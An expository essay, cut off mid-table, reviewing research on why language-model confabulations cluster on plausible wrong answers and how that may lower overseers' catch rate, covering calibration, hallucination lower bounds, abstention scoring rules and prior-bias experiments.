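# Why AI confabulations follow plausible patterns, and what that does to human error detection

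## What a confabulation is and the argument to be tested

A confabulation is a false answer that a language model presents as established fact. The model makes it up because it lacks a fact or fails to use one it has. Most of the literature uses the wider term hallucination, which covers any fluent output that is false or unsupported. The practical worry is that a wrong answer that looks right may get past the person whose job is to catch it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) gives the popular form of this worry, that people easily spot obvious hallucinations and the convincing ones are the problem.

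Put that way, the argument is close to a truism. The more interesting claim is that a model's errors tend to fall where a reader is least likely to object, so people catch fewer of them than they would if the same number fell at random.

### How a language model answers

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer s₁ … sₙ to a question x is therefore a product:

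P(s₁ … sₙ | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × P(sₙ | s₁ … sₙ₋₁, x)

Because each token comes from a random draw, the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ. At a low temperature the draw nearly always lands on the most likely token, and at a temperature of 1 it follows the model's probabilities.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build these models. Developers first pre-train a base model on a very large body of text, and this model does little except continue text in a likely way. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by training it further on selected examples and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct.

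A school quiz illustrates the other terms. The Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* imagines a pupil who never learned that Eli Whitney invented the cotton gin, but who knows that Thomas Edison is the answer to perhaps one in ten "who invented" questions in American history. That 10% is a prior, which is the probability of an answer based on past patterns, before considering the details of the question. For a language model, those patterns come from its training data. The pupil is calibrated if the probabilities they assign match how often the answers are right, for example if they give Edison a 10% chance every time and Edison is right 10% of the time. A teacher who has lost the answer key and has to decide whether to accept "Edison" is an overseer.

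To measure calibration in models that write free text, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked a model the same question many times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among all the questions where its confidence is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that this is because a base model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy could predict text better by shifting some probability away from its most common answer, and pre-training should already have made such an easy improvement.

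Post-training tends to undo this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but it also raised calibration error (roughly, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) by 13.1%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem partly to developers usually measuring accuracy and rarely calibration. Overseers almost always work with the post-trained version.

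### Two meanings of confabulation

The term "confabulation" comes from neurology. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts how Korsakoff described confabulation in patients with amnesia and how Bonhoeffer, in 1901, distinguished a type that fills a gap in memory. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient with frontal damage who sincerely said he had been married for 4 months, when it had been 30 years, and accounted for his four children by saying they were adopted.

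AI researchers borrowed the term but define it in conflicting ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., *Nature*, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly names the KRAS G12C mutation and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D. Another model, asked what the protein STARD10 does, gave four different functions in four attempts. The definition explicitly excludes errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. This usage has spread to papers such as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, which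 describes confabulations as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent across repeated runs.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define "confabulation" in almost the opposite way. They take a question that the model got wrong and ask it again using up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings. If any attempt yields the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Kim and colleagues call the error a confabulation only if every attempt fails and the model never expresses doubt. The sotorasib error, Farquhar's own example, is a semantic illusion by this test because some runs get it right. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

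The share of errors that count as confabulations in this stricter sense depends heavily on the instructions. Kim and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and short factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the questions the models first got wrong were confabulations and 62% were semantic illusions. Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" cut the confabulation share to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. Some of that drop follows from the definition, because one expression of uncertainty anywhere in the battery reclassifies a question that the model never answers correctly.

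Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, uses the word in a third sense, only for answers that fall outside the region of topically appropriate responses, such as those that invent institutions or mechanisms. So a model that named Sydney as the capital of Australia on every run, however the question was phrased, would be confabulating according to Kim, but not according to Farquhar or Marín.

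The definition at the start of this section covers both arbitrary and persistent errors, if the model made the answer up. It excludes falsehoods that a model repeats from its training text, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats as a separate source of error. An overseer often cannot tell from the outside whether a model made up a falsehood or repeated it.

Wrong answers can be scattered, differing from one attempt to the next, or clustered, repeating the same value, and this distinction matters more than the label. Farquhar's confabulations are scattered by definition, while Kim's can be clustered, although persistence does not guarantee it, because a model can be wrong on 30 attempts in 30 different ways. The Llama model in that study gave word-for-word identical responses across conditions only 34% of the time, while its classification agreed 85% of the time. Since different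 wordings can carry the same answer, those figures do not show how tightly the errors cluster.

If someone asks about STARD10 four times and gets four different functions, the disagreement warns them that something is wrong. There is no such warning when they ask for the capital of Australia and get Sydney all four times, and the agreement, if anything, reassures them. Automatic checks that look for disagreement between runs, such as semantic entropy, have the same problem. According to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), agreement between samples is informative about correctness when the right answers form one group and the wrong ones are scattered.

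Plausible errors need not be clustered, though. Another example from Astral Codex Ten is the sentence "I went out with my friend Mr. ____". Smith is the best single guess, but a model that samples from its prior will produce many surnames over many runs, nearly all of them unremarkable. Errors cluster more when the prior has one tall peak than when it is flat, but in either case they can look reasonable one at a time, which is how an overseer usually sees them.

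### The argument

In what follows, plausibility means how likely an answer looks to a judge who has not checked it. A prior-following error is a wrong answer that the model gives because its prior favours it, and a random error is a wrong answer drawn without regard to how likely it looks. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that an overseer rejects. The argument then runs:

1. A model that lacks the fact answers from its prior.
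2. Overseers who cannot check an answer use its plausibility as a sign of truth.
3. What looks plausible to people overlaps with what the model's prior favours.

Conclusion: overseers catch these errors less often than they would catch random errors.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the cotton gin question has four possible wrong answers. When the model errs, its answer is Edison 70% of the time and each of three more obscure names 10% of the time. The teacher without the key accepts Edison 50% of the time and each of the other names 10% of the time. The teacher then accepts 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38% of the model's errors, a catch rate of 62%. If the errors were spread evenly over the four names, the teacher would accept 20% of them, a catch rate of 80%.

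More generally, let there be N possible wrong answers, let q(y) be the chance that the model's error is y, and let a(y) be the chance that the overseer accepts y. The catch rate for random errors minus the catch rate for the model's errors is

Σ q(y) a(y) − (1/N) Σ a(y) = N × Cov(q, a)

where the covariance runs over the wrong answers only. The conclusion is true exactly when this quantity is positive, that is, when the wrong answers that the model favours are also the ones that the overseer tends to let through. The result depends on which wrong answers go into the pool. If the pool includes random strings of letters, the conclusion is trivially true, because anyone would reject those. The comparison is only worth making among answers of the same type, one inventor's name against another.

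It would count against the claim that models answer from their priors if they mostly declined to answer when they lacked a fact. It would also count against the claim if their wrong answers were no more likely, given the patterns in the training data, than other wrong answers of the same type, or if the errors had another cause, such as the model adopting a suggestion in the user's question or making a mistake in a calculation.

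The claim about overseers fails if their acceptance of AI output does not vary with its plausibility. This could happen if they withhold judgement on anything they cannot verify. It could also happen if they trust AI output without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about. A person who accepted everything would miss random errors as often as plausible ones.

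The plausibility must also lie in the answer's content, rather than only in its wording. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. They found that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser, so well-formed wrong answers passed as credible. But an error that doesn't follow the model's priors can be just as well formed, as in "Eli Whitney's rival Ludwig van Beethoven invented the cotton gin." Kim and colleagues observe that current models are fluent by default, so fluency barely distinguishes one answer from another. Similarly, the explanations in Chacón Sartori's *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) stayed coherent whether or not they identified the real cause. Evidence about polish therefore helps explain how many errors people miss overall. To support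 the comparison with random errors, an experiment has to hold polish fixed and vary how likely the answer itself looks.

We can test the claimed overlap between human plausibility and the model's prior by asking people who lack a fact to guess, then checking whether their guesses match the model's errors. Marín collected roughly the human half of such a comparison, 212 answers that one non-expert wrote from memory across nine domains, including a confident account of a flat 15% tax on withdrawals from an American retirement account. If models erred where people would never think to guess, the overlap would be weak. It might also be weak for some overseers and strong for others, since a specialist may find a layman's obvious guess absurd, and a teacher who has seen "Edison" on many quizzes may start to distrust it.

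The argument depends on people and models agreeing about which false answers look true. A high overall correlation between their judgements would not establish this overlap, because both give high probability to many true statements, and that alone makes their judgements agree.

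## Why a model that lacks a fact gives a plausible answer

Most of what a model must learn to predict text is regular. Spelling, grammar and the usual form of an answer recur constantly in the training data, so a base model learns that a question about a birthday calls for a date. The date itself may appear in a single obituary, or nowhere. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

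Their paper contains a theorem about how often a base model must make errors like this, and an argument about why post-training leaves the guessing in place. Together they give good reason to expect a model that lacks a fact to answer anyway, but much less reason to expect one wrong answer over another.

### A lower bound on errors

The theorem concerns a finite set of plausible strings, divided into valid strings, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, which makes the model's task easier, since real text contains plenty. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to strings in E.

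A model could keep err at zero by answering "I don't know" to everything or by only reciting its training text, but it would then predict new text poorly.

The proof compares generating text with a task that looks easier, which the paper calls Is-It-Valid. A classifier sees a string and has to label it as valid or as an error. Half of the test strings come from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are uniformly random errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier: label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise label it an error. If m is the share of test strings that this classifier gets wrong, then

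err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration.

The factor of 2 arises in both kinds of error the classifier can make. It may accept a false string because the model gives that string a probability above 1/|E|. Each false string makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so this adds at least twice as much to err as to m. The classifier may also reject a true string because the model gives that string too little probability. Suppose that such strings make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model then also puts about 30% of its own output below the threshold. Nearly all of that 30% is false, because there are few true strings and each one below the threshold gets at most 1/|E|.

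Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one, and is wrong on half the test. The bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%. Einstein's birthday, by contrast, appears many times in the training text. If a model puts all its probability on the right date, the classifier makes no mistakes and the bound permits an error rate of zero.

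### Why pre-training keeps the calibration term small

Let A be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Then δ is the gap between the share of the model's output that falls in A and the share of real text that does:

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

This is a weak form of calibration because it covers only one threshold. For a weather forecaster, it would mean taking all the days with a forecast chance of rain above some level and checking only that the average forecast for those days matched how often it rained.

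Pre-training minimises a loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over real text. Imagine multiplying the model's probability for every string in A by a number s, then rescaling so that the total is 1 again. The loss changes by

−p(A) log s + log(1 + (s − 1) p̂(A))

and at s = 1 the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), which is δ up to its sign. If 80% of the model's output falls in A but only 70% of real text does, the slope is 0.1, and an s slightly below 1 would lower the loss. By the same reasoning as in Nakkiran and colleagues, pre-training should already have closed such a gap.

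A model can therefore avoid these errors only by giving up calibration. If "I don't know" makes up 10% of responses in real text and a model always gives that response, δ is 0.9 and the bound permits zero errors. For this reason, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* rejects the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise abstained would never hallucinate. The theorem applies to any model, but it implies that errors are unavoidable only for well-calibrated ones. Post-training can in principle move a model away from calibration and towards abstention.

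### Facts that appear once

To turn the bound into a number, one has to know how often the classifier fails, and that depends on the kind of fact. The paper works this out for what it calls arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, which nature picks uniformly at random from a list and independently of every other question. The training text consists of N examples, each of which gives the correct answer to some question or says "I don't know". A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

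err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The second term takes off about half a percentage point for birthdays. The third takes off another half a point if N is a billion, but nearly 12 points if N is a million, so the guarantee is only tight for very large collections of facts.

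Although a model may well memorise a birthday that it saw once, singletons matter because they can be used to estimate how many birthdays it never saw. The method, now known as Good–Turing estimation, is due to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose that 200 of the first 1,000 birthday mentions in a corpus concern people who appear only once. Then the chance that the next mention concerns someone new is about 20%. The training text gives no information about a new person's birthday, because the date is independent of everything in it. A classifier can do no better than a coin toss on these birthdays, which adds 10% to m and therefore 20% to err.

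*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved an earlier version of this result that did not include questions or abstentions. One of its examples is a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Predicting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful on a phone keyboard, but if a model makes up whole sentences of this kind, the vast majority will be false. If half of all such sentences appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the ones it writes. Miao and Kearns later tested the relationship between hallucination, calibration and singletons (facts that appear only once in the training text). Their results largely corroborate it, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the 2025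 paper.

The singleton argument does not explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of error. Researchers want people to find their work, so even an uncited article tends to appear on its author's web page, in a CV and in several indexes. Few references should therefore be singletons, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for pre-training to produce false ones. They suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store every reference.

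Errors of that type fall under another part of the theory, which covers models poorly suited to the task. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the pronoun that determines the answer comes before those two words. It must get at least half of such sentences wrong, however much text it trains on. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK. It receives text as tokens rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and found the one D. A false answer therefore doesn't show that the training text lacked the fact.

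### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about the birthdays it never saw. According to the paper, this happens too little because most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0, so abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is. Even a blind guess at a birthday scores 1/365 on average.

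The paper examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine of them gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10. A fair response that contains factual errors gets 5 or 6, while a response that does not help the user gets 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could easily be graded as unhelpful and so score lower than an answer with errors.

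On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-mini would rank higher, with -4.8 points per 100 questions against -56.2. When the prompt stated that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and overtook o4-mini on accuracy, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. So part of the reason for its lower accuracy before was that it declined questions it would have answered correctly.

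The same study tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With Gemini 3 Pro, this raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error lost a point. But it lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who chose between the two versions on accuracy would keep the one that guesses.

This argument is about incentives, and it links leaderboards to a trained model's behaviour only indirectly. Kalai and colleagues reason that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by benchmark scores, which seems right, but they do not measure how much of the guessing this explains. Some models, such as GPT-5-mini, abstain a lot, so developers can evidently resist the pressure.

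### Scoring rules that make abstention pay

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know". For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* prints 2 for this case, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) The expected score of an answer that has probability p of being right is then

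p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only if p is above 0.75. An answer that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average, and one that is 60% likely loses 0.6. For any threshold the expected score is (p − t)/(1 − t), so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. According to the paper, the rule only provides an incentive and cannot ensure that a model estimates its chance of being right accurately.

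Stating the scoring rule in the prompt has had mixed results so far. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the stakes stated in each question. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 each still gave so many wrong answers that it would have scored higher by abstaining every time. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the penalty grew, even on hard benchmarks where they were very uncertain. Adding a sentence that told them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty made no real difference.

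The wording of the prompt can matter more than the stakes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B with a prompt already used on GPT-4o. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the confidence threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 paraphrases of the prompt, it abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. *I-CALM* (2026) used a prompt that offered 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error, so answering has the higher expected score only above 70% confidence. According to Moon's summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the results were far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors.

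Moon most clearly separated the effect of the confidence threshold from that of the format instructions, using 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have increased abstention or left it unchanged. A model that abstains often may therefore be following the format instructions without comparing its confidence with the threshold. Moon did not test frontier models, and the *Nature* results suggest that those respond to the threshold at least somewhat.

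Training on the rule works better than stating it, though earlier attempts at training failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traced the failure to a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The method samples a group of responses to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses are right and half are wrong, the results are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The threshold changes the size of the penalty, so the division cancels the threshold's effect. The penalty's size affects the results only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

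He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds during training, because t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1 and those questions would otherwise have dominated. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The same base model barely responded to the target when trained on right-or-wrong rewards instead. This is fairly direct evidence that the scoring rule used in training affects how much a model guesses. However, 81% is well short of the 90% target, so even the model trained with the new rewards answered too often at that level.

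### How often a model errs and which error it makes

These results don't predict which wrong answer a model will give. The theorem starts from a set of plausible strings, so it assumes that the errors are plausible and doesn't prove it. There is reason to believe this assumption because, as described at the start of this section, pre-training teaches the regular parts of an answer well but leaves gaps in the irregular parts.

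The result about singletons goes further, because its assumptions rule out clustering. It assumes that the true answer is equally likely to be any item on the list, so the training text gives no reason to prefer one wrong date to another. The paper describes an algorithm that nearly achieves the lower bound. It memorises every answer in the training text and, when it does answer an unseen question, picks each possible answer with equal probability. In the earlier formula for catch rates, q(y) is then the same for every wrong answer, so its covariance with the overseer's acceptance is zero, and an overseer would catch these errors exactly as often as random ones. Kalai's theorem is therefore compatible with plausible errors being no harder to catch than random ones.

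Under the more general bound, if a model's probabilities cleanly separated true strings from false ones, m would be zero and no errors would be required. The required errors come from cases where the probabilities don't separate the two. This suggests that a calibrated model would avoid errors to which it assigns low probability, such as misspellings, and keep making those to which it assigns probabilities similar to those of true statements. A person may still have other grounds for doubting a statement that the model rates as plausible. The bound also gives only the minimum number of errors, and a real model can make others for other reasons.

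Real questions usually have more of a pattern than the theorem assumes, and when some answers are likelier than others, right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing the most probable one. The pupil who knows only that Edison is the answer to one in ten "who invented" questions gets the highest expected mark by writing "Edison" every time, provided no other name is likelier. Guessing names in proportion to how often each is right would mean writing "Edison" only a tenth of the time. The pupil who always writes "Edison" will be right on 10% of the questions, and every error will be the same familiar name. A model that maximises this score should likewise produce clustered errors wherever its prior has a peak.

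Kalai and Vempala's proof requires that no unseen fact be much more likely than the rest. They note that a model might learn the habits of people who eat predictably and hallucinate less. Suppose Alexa Wilkins has a tuna sandwich on nine Tuesdays out of ten. A model that has learned this will be wrong about her Tuesday lunch far less often than one that picks a meal at random. When it is wrong, it will say that she had a tuna sandwich, and anyone who knows her would believe it.

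## When wrong answers cluster on the likeliest answer

The first premise of the argument covers two claims, both consistent with a model answering from its prior. The weak claim is that a wrong answer will be of the right kind, such as a date where the correct answer is a date, or a protein function where it is a protein function. DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday fit this claim, since all were dates, though no two were the same. The strong claim is that wrong answers mostly land on the single value that the prior makes most likely. A model that always answered "tuna sandwich" for Alexa Wilkins would fit this claim, because it would make the same mistake every time.

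The weak claim, that confabulations are the right kind of answer, is easy to accept, but it doesn't distinguish them from random errors, which are also the right kind of answer. The two can be distinguished only if the prior favors some answers over others.

### How often two wrong guesses agree

Suppose that a model answers the same question twice by drawing from its prior, and that both answers are wrong. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i, the chance that the two answers are the same is

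Σ pᵢ² / (Σ pᵢ)²

where both sums run over the wrong answers only. With a flat prior over 365 birthdays there are 364 wrong dates, and the formula gives 1/364, or about 0.3%. Now take a question with four possible answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and suppose that the second answer is the true one. Two wrong guesses then agree with probability

(0.36 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 0.8² = 0.38/0.64

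or about 59%.

Some of that agreement arises because there are only three wrong answers. If they were equally likely, wrong responses would agree 33% of the time, so the unevenness of the prior accounts for the rise from 33% to 59%. If the first answer were the true one, the same prior would give 0.06/0.16, or 38%, only slightly above the 33% expected by chance. So a prior that strongly favors one answer produces strongly clustered errors only when that answer is wrong.

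Wrong answers also agree more often at lower temperatures. For answers one token long, a temperature of T replaces each pᵢ with a number proportional to pᵢ^(1/T). Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the agreement in the four-answer example from 59% to 90%. A model that always takes its top answer gives the 0.6 answer on every run, so all its errors are identical.

Wrong answers cluster this way even if the prior is almost flat. If 3 July is very slightly more probable than any other date for someone's birthday, a model that always takes its top answer will give 3 July every time. Repetition at a low temperature is therefore poor evidence of a strong prior. A better test is to work out in advance which wrong answer is most probable under the prior and then count how often the model gives it.

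### Likely text in place of the right text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, ran an early test of this kind. They reasoned that a program trained to predict internet text would lean towards likely text even in tasks where likelihood should play no part. Their explanation uses Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the input, and the second is the prior. In a task with a fixed procedure, such as decoding a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so the prior should make no difference. But GPT-4 decoded rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places, with 51% accuracy when the hidden sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely.

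Those figures measure how often the model erred. To test predictions about which error it would make, McCoy and colleagues took likely sentences and changed one word in each to an odd but grammatical word with almost the same spelling. One sentence became "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the likelier sentence more often than the correct one. This is good evidence for the strong claim, because the researchers predicted the specific wrong answer beforehand.

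The outputs had much less to do with the input when the cipher was rarer on the internet. GPT-4's answers for rot-10, which shifts letters by 10 places, were on average 68.4 single-character edits away from the right sentence, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. Many of the answers were famous quotations. For example, a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a newspaper came out as "To be or not to be". McCoy and colleagues explain that when a model has learned a task poorly, its estimate of how the input relates to the output is uncertain, so the first factor becomes flatter and the prior has more influence. By the same reasoning, the prior should have the most influence when a model lacks the fact.

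Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, found the same pattern in Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They showed it rows of identical letters and asked how many letters each contained. The lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 100, but the model tended to answer with common numbers such as multiples of ten and never gave most of the others. It scored well on some round lengths and 0% on most of the rest. A model that answers "40" for anything near 40 will be right when there are exactly 40 letters, so high scores on round numbers don't show that it counts those rows better.

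In another of their examples, the model had to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place. It worked out all seven letters correctly, i-n-f-i-d-e-l, but then answered "infield".

That error looks like a failure to use information the model already had, and two further experiments support this reading. In the first, an added instruction not to rely on prior knowledge raised accuracy from 11.5% to 49.2% in counting and from 12.8% to 46.3% in forming acronyms, although it gave the model no new information about the letters. The gain in the cipher task was small, from 31.9% to 34.5%.

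The second experiment trained a single layer of the network on a few thousand examples, none of which shared an answer with the test questions. Accuracy rose to 72.3% in counting and to over 99% in the other two tasks. Some of this gain may have come from the model learning the tasks themselves, since training also somewhat improved multiplication, where the prior should matter little. But the gains were much larger where the prior had been a problem. After training, counting accuracy no longer peaked at round numbers but fell as the rows got longer, as expected from ordinary miscounting.

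### Altered pictures of familiar things

Ciphers and rows of letters are artificial tasks. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed edited pictures of familiar things to models that take both images and text. The pictures included birds with three legs, dogs with five, an Adidas shoe with four stripes, and flags with a star too many or too few. The researchers asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Before the test, they wrote down the answer that common knowledge would suggest for each picture.

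The five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05% overall and 2.12% for animals. Overall, 75.70% of their answers matched the expected default, which means roughly nine in ten errors were the default answer. That share is approximate because the set includes both original and altered optical illusions.

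Models might also give the default answer so often because they miss small changes. Most of the edits changed a single element, so the default was usually one away from the truth, and a model that overlooked the fifth leg of a dog would also answer "four". But when Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name on the picture, accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 percentage points, although the name made nothing harder to see. The background also helps a model recognise the subject, so removing it left fewer cues to the usual answer. Accuracy rose to 38.14%, and the share of default answers fell to 35.12%. By the same rough calculation, a little under 60% of the remaining errors were then on the default, so the errors were also more scattered.

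On the questions that Vo and colleagues analysed, the models gave the default answer less often the longer they reasoned. Their accuracy rose to about 40% and then declined, so beyond that point they made more errors overall but fewer default ones.

Wrong answers can also cluster on a default that comes from the picture in front of the model rather than from training data. In one part of the test, Vo and colleagues showed the models grids of their own invention, which the models could not have memorised. The number of circles or marks per cell followed a regular pattern in all but one cell. Of the wrong counts for that cell, 56.02% matched the number the pattern predicted.

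### Two candidates and a tempting cue

In these experiments the models erred on questions where a familiar answer competed with evidence they were given. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of that competition and a set of questions, TrapQA, to test it. In one example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the person needs to bring the car.

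In their model, a prompt activates "paths", each consisting of a cue and something that the model associates with it. One path here leads from "50 metres" to short trips and then to walking. The other leads from "car wash" to the need to bring a car, and then to driving. The probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the paths:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(path | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, path)

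Each path also has a prior weight π, which reflects how often its cue and association occur in the training text. Hu and colleagues call the wrong path a shortcut if its π is larger than that of the correct path. Let c be the probability that a path, once followed, leads to its own answer. Their theorem is that, approximately,

P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≥ (π_shortcut / π_correct) × (c_shortcut / c_correct) ≥ 1

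If the shortcut is nine times as common as the correct path and the two values of c are equal, the model will give the wrong answer nine times as often as the right one.

The theorem relies on the strong assumption that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates. This is close to the conclusion itself, because if the rest of the prompt makes no difference, only the prior determines the outcome, and the shortcut is by definition the path with the larger prior. Hu and colleagues also assume that c is at least as large for the shortcut as for the correct path.

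An extension in the appendix is more informative because it accounts for the prompt's effect. Suppose the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of any path by at most B. Then, under a similar condition on c, the shortcuts still win if their combined prior weight is more than B² times that of the correct paths. If B is 3, the shortcuts need more than nine times the prior weight. A strong prior therefore outweighs weak evidence, but the theorem does not show how much weight real models give to the evidence.

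For the first part of TrapQA, Hu and colleagues took 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages and found the pairs with the most similar profiles. Gemini then wrote a short biography that fit both scientists in each pair, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. A typical question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture, was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received a Nobel Prize, and asks whether this is Albert Einstein or Edward Witten. The answer is Witten. Filtering left 2,925 questions.

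In separate conversations, the models also answered a yes-or-no question about the deciding fact for each scientist, in this example whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did. If a model got both right, Hu and colleagues counted the facts as known.

| Model and setting | Wrong answers | Wrong answers when both facts were known | Share of errors where both facts were known |
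| --- | --- | --- | --- |
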